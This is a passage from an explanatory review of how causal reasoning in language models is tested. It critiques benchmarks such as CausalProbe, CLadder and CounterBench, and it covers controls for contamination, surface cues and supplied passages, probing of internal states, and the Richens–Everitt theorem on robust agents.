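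Chi and colleagues write that accuracy falls steadily as the material gets newer, and conclude that freshness is the main cause. Their table doesn't quite fit that description, because three of the four models scored 7 to 8 points higher on CausalNet than on e-CARE, which is older. They suggest that CausalNet's text may resemble the training data because ChatGPT wrote it. That is possible, but it makes freshness harder to define.

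The easy and hard sets come from the same articles, so they are equally fresh, but every model scored 5 to 7 points lower on the hard one. Writing the questions differently can therefore lower scores by about that much on its own. The number of options may matter too. COPA and e-CARE offer two, so guessing gets half the answers right. A third version of CausalProbe has up to four right answers per question, so it must offer at least four options. If the easy and hard sets also offer at least four, guessing would get no more than a quarter right.

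CausalProbe also includes a background passage with each question, and these passages improved scores substantially. A model that had never seen the news could therefore find some answers in the prompt, so a low score doesn't simply show that it lacked stored knowledge.

### The membership check

Chi and colleagues also used a membership check, Min-K% Prob, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. It averages the log-probabilities of the text's least likely tokens, for example the lowest 10%. The assumption is that an unfamiliar text, unlike a familiar one, will contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

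For Llama 3, the average negative log-probability of the least likely 10% of tokens was 16.6 on COPA and 9.0 on the easy news questions. The method assumes that text with more surprising tokens, and so a higher figure, is less familiar to the model. By that assumption, COPA should be the less familiar text. Chi and colleagues treat the lower figure as the sign of fresh text, which reverses the assumption they describe in their appendix.

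This probably doesn't mean that Llama 3 had seen the 2024 news. COPA consists of very short sentences, which give a model little context for predicting the next word, while GPT-3.5 tends to write predictable prose. Sets that differ so much in style and length are hard to compare with this check. The publication dates are much better evidence, though Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have read about similar events.

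A stronger control would use the same newspapers and the same question-writing program for articles from several years. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021 and Claude 3 Opus's in August 2023, so articles from 2022 would be new to GPT-3.5 but not to Claude. If exposure matters, GPT-3.5 should do worse on questions from 2022 than on those from 2020, and Claude should not. Differences in difficulty between the years would affect both models. CausalProbe-2024 can no longer test current models on unseen material, since its articles and questions have been public for more than two years.

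### A classifier that ignores the causal problem

Clarke and colleagues looked for surface cues in CLadder by reading the code that generates it and training simple programs on its questions. They generated 9,866 new questions and found several ways to answer without causal reasoning.

The questions on collider bias are the clearest case in which the wording alone determines the answer. They describe two causes of a shared effect and ask whether one cause affects the other. The code always sets the answer to "no" if the question asks whether X affects Y, and to "yes" if it asks whether X does not affect Y. The prompt includes a correlation, but the code never uses it to determine the answer.

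Other patterns have exceptions. Many questions about average treatment effects list the outcome's rate without the treatment and then with it. Comparing the first two figures and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time. In the easy version of CLadder, the causal effects in each story also have consistent directions, so the story alone often predicts the answer.

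To measure how well such patterns alone predict correct answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of simple decision trees that vote on the answer. They gave it features such as the question's length, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether the question contained words such as "increase" and "not". It had no representation of the graph. It was 87% accurate on questions it had not trained on. The table compares it with GPT-5.5.

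| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |

They also fine-tuned four open-weight models, of 3 to 32 billion parameters, on public CLadder questions. The models scored between 52% and 64% before training, and all passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. Copies of CLadder are common online, so commercial models may well have been trained on it too. Clarke and colleagues note that the developers of the CausalARC grid puzzles saw OpenAI's o4-mini produce CLadder-style text without being asked to.

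Clarke and colleagues conclude that recent models most likely score well because they learned these patterns in training. Their results clearly establish a weaker claim, that a high score on CLadder alone is not evidence of causal reasoning. The table supports their conclusion about training less well. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should have done best on the collider questions, but GPT-5.5 got only 57% of them right when it answered directly. With reasoning, it got 94% of the deterministic counterfactuals right, although the forest did no better than guessing on them.

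Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. Exposure to CLadder in training can't fully explain that gain, because the model presumably had the same training in both conditions. Reasoning might have helped it apply learned patterns or do the calculation.

Some of the "superficial" rules are also correct methods. In the edited antibiotic problem, for example, comparing the two overall rates was correct. The forest succeeded on the treatment-effect questions, which shows that those questions don't require choosing between methods. They therefore can't distinguish a model that compares overall rates only when that is valid from one that always does so.

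### Deleting what the answer requires

Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both from the start of each CLadder question. This lowered the overall accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models don't use information that formal causal reasoning requires.

The models might also have inferred the missing graph from the rest of the question. These questions used familiar names, so a model could often guess the graph, as in the antibiotic problem. The remaining figures also give hints, because separate rates for each level of a third variable suggest adjusting for it. Repeating the deletion with nonsense names would remove only the hints from the names. A test of directed response, which changes the graph and keeps the figures, would be better than deletion.

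In a harsher test, they deleted the first probability, the second, or all the figures. They expected the models' accuracy to drop to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 percentage points above that in all three versions.

For the first two versions, 50% is too low an estimate of the accuracy a model could reach by guessing. Suppose a question asks which of two rates is higher, and only one of them, 80%, is still visible. The sensible guess is that the visible rate is higher, because it is above 50%. If both rates are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, guessing "higher" when the visible rate is above 50% and "lower" when it is below is right 75% of the time, with no surface cue or knowledge of the topic. CLadder doesn't draw its figures quite this way, but a careful guesser could still beat chance. Some CLadder questions also contain no probabilities, so the step of deleting a probability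 leaves them unchanged.

Deleting all the figures removes this explanation, so a score above chance must come from something else. The source could be the generator's patterns, such as the fixed answers to the collider questions, or recall, since a model can guess that smoking raises the risk of disease without seeing any rates. The experiment shows that the models could answer without the evidence, but not whether they used patterns or recall. The models also had to guess, because CLadder accepts only "yes" and "no". Offering "cannot tell" as a third answer would avoid this.

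Clarke and colleagues ran each question 100 times on GPT-5.2, then removed single tokens and ran each altered version 100 times. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" made it wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question with different names, it was right only 8% of the time, but removing any one of several unimportant tokens raised its accuracy.

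No account of causal computation predicts such behaviour. But these questions asked for an overall probability, which takes arithmetic but no causal inference, and GPT-5.2 apparently answered them without reasoning first. It got 75% of this type right without reasoning and 99% with it. The test shows that its direct answers were fragile, and is worth repeating on intervention questions with reasoning switched on.

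### Chance scores on CounterBench

A model that has learned to reason about causes should also do well on a similar benchmark written by others. Clarke and colleagues tested models on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract names and phrasing close to CLadder's. Every commercial model they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as random guessing. They conclude that high scores on CLadder don't carry over to other tests.

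In *The Illusion of What If*, however, six frontier models scored between 76.7% and 85.7% on CounterBench. GPT-5.5, which was in both studies, scored 83.6% there but 51.9% in Clarke and colleagues' test, and 50.3% when they let it reason. A difference of more than 30 points on what should be the same benchmark has to come from the set-up. The two studies may have used different versions of CounterBench or very different prompts. Clarke and colleagues labelled their version "CounterBench Alpha" and asked for a one-word answer.

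The pattern of the low scores also suggests that the set-up caused them. GPT-3.5, GPT-5.5 and a three-billion-parameter Qwen model all scored about 50%, with differences no larger than chance would produce. A hard benchmark would normally separate such unequal models at least a little, and misleading surface cues would push scores below 50% as well as above it.

A scrambled answer key can't fully explain the chance scores if all the models were graded with the same key. The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and the models fine-tuned on CLadder scored between 59% and 72%. No model could score that well against random labels, so the key must contain real information.

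Other faults could also explain all of the results. If the program that read the responses usually recorded the same answer, accuracy would be near 50% on a balanced set, whatever the models wrote. If the prompt left out the sentences that state the causal rules, the models would have had to guess, while the forest could still have used a link between a question's wording and its answer. There is no direct evidence that either happened. Counting how often each model said "yes" and reading 20 complete prompts and responses would probably show whether either did.

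The forest's score is also a problem for Clarke and colleagues' explanation of the CLadder results. If the surface patterns in CLadder carry over to CounterBench well enough for a simple classifier to score 79%, then frontier models that relied on the same patterns should have beaten chance there too. The researchers acknowledge that the models don't seem to use the same combination of features as the forest.

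### Controls for supplied passages

Adding a relevant retrieved passage makes the prompt longer, adds text on the topic, and may give the model the answer, so any of these changes could explain a higher score. An irrelevant passage of the same length controls for the added length. Suppose a model gets 60% right with no passage, 55% with an irrelevant one and 75% with the relevant one. The content of the relevant passage then adds about 20 points rather than 15, because the extra length lowered the score by 5. If the irrelevant passage had raised the score to 65%, the content would add only 10. Every condition should use the same questions so that the scores can be compared with a paired test.

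A passage from another question is a closer match. The experimenter can shuffle the passages among the questions, so both conditions contain the same texts and only the pairing differs. This controls for style and general topic as well as length. A medical passage about a different disease might still mention the one in the question, so the experimenter should avoid pairs that share important names.

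Both controls are worth running because text that should make no difference often does. The filler in Dettki and colleagues' experiments affected the results, as did the scrambled records in Xun's. In Chi and colleagues' study, adding retrieved facts from a small general-knowledge collection lowered Claude 3 Opus's score on e-CARE from 86.1% to 83.6%. Without a comparison using irrelevant passages of the same length, we can't tell whether the content of those facts lowered the score or any added text would have.

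Models also differ in how readily they follow a passage over their stored knowledge. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small models problems whose premises contradicted known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller. The paper describes the models as consistently reciting what they had memorised. That is too strong, since both still got more than a third of the problems right, but stored knowledge clearly had a large influence.

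*Accept or Repair* (2026) compares ways to increase the influence of the passage. One method compares each token's probability with the passage to its probability with the question alone, then favours the tokens that the passage made more likely. This raised average accuracy by 7.8 points when the passages contained altered facts, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. Another method uses a different question's passage as the baseline instead of the question alone. The first comparison captures the effect of having any passage, while the second comes closer to the effect of having the right one. An experimenter measuring accuracy must choose between the same two baselines.

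### Paraphrase, relevance and copying

Paraphrasing a passage tests whether a model's answer depends on the exact wording. Back-translation was meant to do the same in the layered retrieval study. Someone needs to check that each paraphrase keeps every causal relation and its direction, and some paraphrases should change the order in which cause and effect appear.

Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of their passages for relevance by hand. For a fuller check, two people who have not seen the model's answers could sort the passages into those that state the answer, those that supply a missing premise and those that don't help. If accuracy rises as much with the unhelpful passages as with the others, the content of the passages is not responsible for the increase. If accuracy rises only when the passage states the answer, copying is a likely explanation.

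Altered passages need further checks. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) builds questions by replacing names across tables, text and databases. Its researchers checked whether the chain of reasoning still held together, whether each new name was of the right type, and whether the final answer followed from the altered chain. Reading some of the responses is still necessary, because a model can reach the right answer through a wrong intermediate step, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in one of the paper's examples.

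The most direct control for copying is a program that can only copy. For the medical sentences, it could accept a sentence whenever the names appear in the same order in the passage. If this program scored about as well as GPT-4 with the original passage, the experiment would not be evidence that GPT-4 does more than matching. If GPT-4 did much better, particularly on sentences the program got wrong, that kind of copying would not fully explain its score.

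*The Illusion of What If* applies a similar idea to long answers. Its benchmark has 220 open questions about what would follow if something in history or nature had been different, and another language model grades the explanations. The researchers submitted responses that only restated the question to see how much credit repetition alone would earn. These scored 6 out of 100, compared with 65 for GPT-5.5's real answers. When they asked GPT-5.5 for longer and shorter answers, its score changed by less than one point. The scores evidently depend on more than repeated wording and length, but they can't show whether a good explanation came from reasoning or from accounts of similar scenarios in the training text.

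The table lists what each control should show if a model computes its answers from the causal information in the prompt.

| Control | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables consistently | Accuracy stays the same | It falls most on familiar topics |
| Match questions from before and after training ended | Accuracy is similar | It falls at each model's own cut-off date |
| Train a simple classifier on surface features | It scores far below the model | It matches the model on the same types of question |
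| Delete necessary information and allow "cannot tell" | The model says it cannot tell | It still gives correct answers |
| Use an independent benchmark | Accuracy is similar | It falls sharply; if all models score at chance, check the set-up |
| Add an irrelevant passage of equal length | Accuracy matches that with no passage | It rises or falls |
| Shuffle passages among questions | The gain disappears | Much of the gain remains |
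| Paraphrase the passage | The gain remains | It depends on exact wording or order |
| Check passages for relevance by hand | Only useful passages help | Unhelpful passages help as much |
| Run a program that only copies | It scores far below the model | It scores about as well |

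## When the same answers fit several explanations

Controls rule out some explanations for a result but usually leave more than one. Adding text to a prompt can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, and editing that text can flip an answer in the predicted direction. For each of these results, the table gives two explanations and a further test that would distinguish them.

| Result | One explanation | Another explanation | Further test |
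|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | The model copied a stated answer | It combined premises from the text | Supply only the premises, then reverse one |
| Accuracy stays the same | The model already knew the answers | It could not use the text | Use invented names in the text and the questions |
| Accuracy falls | Any extra text distracts the model | The content of this text misled it | Substitute irrelevant text of the same length |
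| The answer flips as predicted | The model worked out the new answer | It applied a rule tied to familiar problems | Make the change in an unfamiliar kind of graph |

Suppose a model scores 90% on a set of questions with or without a passage. When the names are replaced with invented ones, the model has nothing to recall, and it scores 50% without the passage. If adding the passage raises that score to 88%, the model can use the passage but didn't need it for the original questions. If the score stays near 50%, the model can't use the passage.

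Both explanations can be partly right. Scrambled records harmed Xun's small model, for example, but real ones harmed it more.

### A right answer that the model doesn't give

*Causal Tongue-Tie* presents evidence that models often represent the right answer internally but output a different one. The researchers used 80 CLadder questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as "smoking prevents lung cancer."

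As a model reads a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers took the list for the last token, called the state, and trained a linear probe to read the answer from it. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

probability of yes = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the state, w contains the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained the probe on questions whose premises agree with common sense, then applied it unchanged to questions whose premises contradict common sense. The language model stayed the same throughout.

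They tested nine models from the Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time for every model, but the models' own yes/no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Larger models were not much more accurate in their answers, since the Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters both scored 50%.

The researchers checked several other explanations:

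- **A lucky choice of layer.** They had picked the best layer for each model, but the probe still scored at least 91.9% at layers fixed in advance.
- **An answer the model was already about to give.** When they fed the intermediate states straight into the model's own output step, it scored only 50% to 58%.
- **A probe that memorises topics.** When they assigned a random label to each topic, the probe averaged only 64% to 69%.

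The probe may have detected only which way round a question was, and none of these checks rules that out. Each question had a partner with cause and effect swapped, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether cancer causes smoking, so a probe could do very well this way. The researchers acknowledge that the label it learned was partly confounded with the question's format. The random labels would not reveal this, because a question and its partner always got the same one. A probe trained on one wording also averaged only 67% on other wordings.

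The models' answers don't fit the claim that they fall back on common sense, either. A model that gave only familiar answers should score near 0% on questions that contradict common sense, not 50%. Two of the nine models answered "yes" to every question and scored 47.5%, the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 50% on the questions that contradict common sense and only 54% on those that agree with it. It was bad at these yes/no questions in general, so conflict with common sense is unlikely to be the main reason for its errors.

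The researchers base their claim about the probe mainly on a stricter test with six kinds of short problem. Some describe a direct effect, while others describe only a common cause or a correlation. Two kinds have the same observational figures and differ only in the information they give about an intervention. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, both the probe and the model itself got every problem right. The best evidence that the probe reads causal structure therefore comes from problems the model already answers correctly.

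Changing the form of the answer gives better support for the idea that a model can work out the right answer but fail to express it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% of the time when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B. In at least one analysis the right arrow was always A, but a general preference for A is unlikely to explain the result, because the model scored below 40% when A and B stood for yes and no. A bigger problem is that the two forms test different things. If the premise is that smoking prevents cancer, the right arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, as it would from ordinary knowledge, so a model could pick it without using the premise.

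### Editing the internal state

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is in the model's internal state, not that the model uses it. The probe has its own weights, fitted to the right answers. Suppose the state records both the prompt's premise that smoking prevents cancer and the usual claim that it causes cancer. The probe will learn to rely on the premise, but the model's output step may rely on the usual claim.

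To find out what a model uses, an experimenter has to change the model's internal state and see whether the output changes. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers found the direction along which the states for a question and its reverse typically differ, and erased it. For 30 pairs of commonsense questions, this removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the question and for its reverse. Erasing a random direction made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to use this direction to tell the two questions apart.

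Shifting the state along the same direction hardly changed the answers. On the 80 questions that contradict common sense, the largest shift raised the share of "yes" answers from 67.5% to 71.3%, which is three questions. There are several possible reasons:

- The answer may depend on many directions at once, so that changing one is not enough.
- The shifts may have been too small. The average position along the direction was 24.1 for these questions and 26.3 for commonsense ones, only about half a standard deviation apart.
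- The researchers moved every question to the same position, whatever its right answer. Even if this had changed many answers, it would have made some right and others wrong.

With 80 questions, the experiment also could not reliably detect a change in accuracy of less than about 10 points.

Replacing the whole state had a larger effect. For each of 42 questions the model had got wrong, the researchers replaced the state with the state from a commonsense question it had got right. This corrected 24 answers (57%). States from randomly chosen questions corrected 13 (31%), and putting a question's own state back corrected none.

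However, they replaced the state at the model's last layer, where only the output step remains. The model should then give the other question's answer, which will often be right by accident when the only options are yes and no. The result shows that the final state determines the answer, which must be true in a network of this design, but not that the right answer was already present in the states that led to errors.

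### A learned rule that passes both kinds of test

A correct answer can be just as hard to interpret. Clarke and colleagues found that many of CLadder's treatment-effect questions can be answered with a rule that compares the first two rates and checks whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". The rule doesn't use the causal graph, but a model following it would pass a renaming test, because the rule ignores names. The model would also pass a test of directed response that swapped the two rates or replaced "increase" with "decrease", because the rule gives the new right answer in both cases.

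Changing the graph would expose that rule, but not a slightly better one. For the antibiotic problem, a model might have learned to compare recovery rates separately for severe and mild patients if the prompt says that severity affected who got the antibiotic, and to compare the totals otherwise. This rule gives the right answer for both versions of the graph sentence, with any names and figures.

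To catch it, an experimenter needs a graph the rule doesn't cover. Suppose the graph sentence becomes "Severity affected which ward a patient was in, and the ward affected who got the antibiotic." The prompt no longer states directly that severity affected who got the antibiotic, so applying the rule means comparing the totals and answering no. But severity still affected treatment through the ward, so the separate rates are the correct ones and the answer is still yes. A model that follows the arrows should get this right even if it has never seen such a problem.

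A longer rule could also cover wards, and a still longer one could cover other graphs. A rule that gave the right answer for every graph would be a method of causal inference, so it would be odd to dismiss it as a pattern. It is therefore useful to ask how far a model's success extends beyond the kinds of graph it was probably trained on.

### What robust behaviour can prove

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a mathematical argument that success across enough changes does require a causal model. The paper considers an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to get a high score. Suppose someone intervenes on the agent's environment and tells it what they changed, and after every such intervention the agent makes the choices that give the best possible average score. The paper proves that an observer could then work out, from the agent's choices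 alone, the causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects the score.

The monsoon example illustrates the idea behind the proof. An agent bets on whether there will be traffic jams, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone holds a lottery that brings on the monsoon with probability p and otherwise clears the streets. If the monsoon leads to jams 80% of the time, the chance of a jam is 0.8p. The agent should bet on jams when this is above 0.5, which means when p is above 0.625. An observer who sees the agent switch its bet at 0.625 can calculate:

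P(jam | do(monsoon)) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

Other lotteries reveal other parts of the graph. For example, suppose someone also forces umbrella sales up or down whenever the lottery brings on the monsoon. If the switching point doesn't move, umbrella sales have no effect on jams during a monsoon.

If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the observer can recover an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may leave out weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough for an agent to choose well after interventions.

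In the theorem, saying that the agent has "learned" a causal model means that its choices contain the same information as the model. The agent doesn't have to store anything that looks like a graph. This fits the definition of causal computation used here, which allows any internal process, but it also means the theorem doesn't identify which process the agent uses.

A set of test questions differs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways.

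| Assumption of the theorem | Typical set of causal questions |
|---|---|
| The agent does well after interventions on every variable, and after every lottery over them | The questions cover a limited sample of changes |
| Regret is small after each change | The result is an average score |
| The agent has learned about one environment | Each prompt describes a new one |
| The agent's choice does not affect the environment | Usually true, since answering changes nothing |
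| The best choice depends on how the environment behaves | True if the right answer varies with the premises |

The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the score but never its average.

The limited number of questions matters most, because a table of stored answers could score perfectly on any finite set of questions and fail on the next one. A finite set can still narrow the possibilities. If the agent bets against jams when p is 0.60 and on them when p is 0.65, it acts as if the monsoon leads to jams between 77% and 83% of the time. An experimenter could ask a language model such questions to check whether its answers fit one consistent set of causal beliefs.

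If a prompt states the graph, a right answer may show that the language model can use a causal model it was given, while the theorem is about one that the agent has learned. The theorem also does not cover decisions that change the environment, such as prescribing the antibiotic. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such decisions, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case.

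### People are sensitive to wording too

Invariance tests treat sensitivity to irrelevant details as a sign that a model isn't reasoning. By that standard, people often aren't reasoning either. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems with two possible answers. People averaged 71% correct, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemma-4-12B, the model whose errors most resembled people's, got 61%.

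In one problem, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly said colder. When the problem used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% said colder. People usually turn on a stove to cook something, so many readers may have assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew, and their answers may not show a failure of reasoning.

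Problems about directions leave less room for such assumptions. If something is north of Ali, it is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. People were right 64% of the time when the thing was distant, such as a city, and 58% when it was near, such as a painting. The difference is much smaller than in the stew problem, and neither score is far above guessing.

Carelessness doesn't explain all the errors. When people in a second group were later shown the problems they had got wrong, they often repeated the mistake and wrote a justification for it.

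Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation that determined the answer, such as north or south. Disabling the content heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while disabling the relation heads had less effect than disabling random ones. The researchers conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning.

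The evidence about people is indirect because nobody can disable parts of a person's brain in the same way. The content heads also tended to be in earlier layers, and the researchers did not match the random heads by layer. Some of the effect may therefore come from disrupting early processing that later layers depend on.

They suggest that pattern matching suits everyday problems because the details usually matter. A rule that treats all objects alike is useful in arithmetic, but predicting what will happen when an object falls off a table requires knowing what the object is.

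These errors don't show that people can't reason causally. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that someone who gets the painting problem wrong can also step back and see the mistake. The error shows that the person didn't use a general method that time, but they may still have one. Likewise, a model's failure on an invariance test should count as good evidence about how it answered those questions and weaker evidence about what it could do. But making human-like mistakes doesn't show that a model can reason. We know that people can because they also notice their errors, design experiments and solve unfamiliar problems, and we need the same kind of evidence for a model.

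### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they actually do on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the distinction to language models. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may make mistakes in dim light, but he still has the ability. If he had memorised which vases in the test were forgeries, he could get a perfect score without having the ability.

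One proposal is that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". To count as trying, the model must change its answer when something relevant to the task changes, and keep the same answer when only irrelevant details change. This is close to the directed response and invariance requirements introduced earlier, except that the changed answer doesn't have to be right. The evaluator uses this test to identify which answers count as attempts, then scores only those.

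The proposal could change the results considerably. GPT-4o scored 52% on the stories from the web that contradicted its stored knowledge, but an evaluator who set aside the answers that ignored the story might find that most of the rest were right. Harding and Sharadin warn that evidence for an ability becomes less reliable as evaluators discard more answers. The overall score still matters, because users also need to know how often the model will ignore the story.

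Counting success under any conditions as evidence of an ability creates another difficulty, because the conditions might supply the ability. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, worked examples with written reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on one form of question from 11% to 79%. But the researchers note that the examples gave the model a general rule for answering, so the prompt may have taught the model what to say rather than revealed what it could already do. Testing the same prompt on problems that the rule doesn't fit would help distinguish these explanations.

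Harding and Sharadin accept that a test of answers alone can't distinguish two abilities that produce the same answers in all conditions. They suggest looking inside the model in such cases, but the experiments on internal states show that this evidence can be ambiguous too.

The distinction matters less when a model succeeds, and current reasoning models succeed on many of these tests. All the models in *Causal Tongue-Tie* date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have done well on CLadder's anti-commonsense questions, at the blicket game and at designing their own experiments. In tests by Clarke and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.4% on new CLadder questions when it answered directly and 93.5% with reasoning.

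With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest on the collider-bias questions, at 70%. Its scores, like GPT-5.5's, therefore don't fit the idea that it had simply learned the generator's patterns. On CounterBench it scored about 50%, as did every other commercial model in that doubtful set-up.

The claim that language models in general can't answer new causal questions from stated premises is therefore no longer plausible. It is less clear how they do it, and models that succeed on short, explicit problems may still choose the wrong causal assumptions when none are stated.

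### Recalled facts as part of reasoning

Most causal reasoning outside a test needs both recall and causal computation, which have so far appeared as rival explanations. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge which patients are at risk without first experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. The doctor recalls these facts and works out what they imply for the new ward.

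A model can answer a causal question by recalling the conclusion or by combining premises it recalls. For example, it may remember that smoking causes cancer, or it may work this out from how smoke damages cells and how damaged cells become tumours. To test whether a model can combine premises, an experimenter can ask about each one separately, then ask a question that requires all of them and is unlikely to appear in any training text. If the model knows the premises but gets the combined question wrong, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the error.

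Causal knowledge that a model recalls can be useful even without any reasoning. For example, an analyst who has only measurements of altitude and temperature needs to know which affects the other, and a model can supply the answer from recall. For this purpose, the answer has to be true, but it doesn't matter whether the model inferred it or read it.

As Harding and Sharadin recount, Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen pairs of known causes and effects. They warned that a model might answer well because it has memorised the questions rather than because it has the ability the test is meant to measure. GPT-4's score on those pairs is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a relation that nobody has written about, but an analyst working on a well-studied topic could still find its answers useful.
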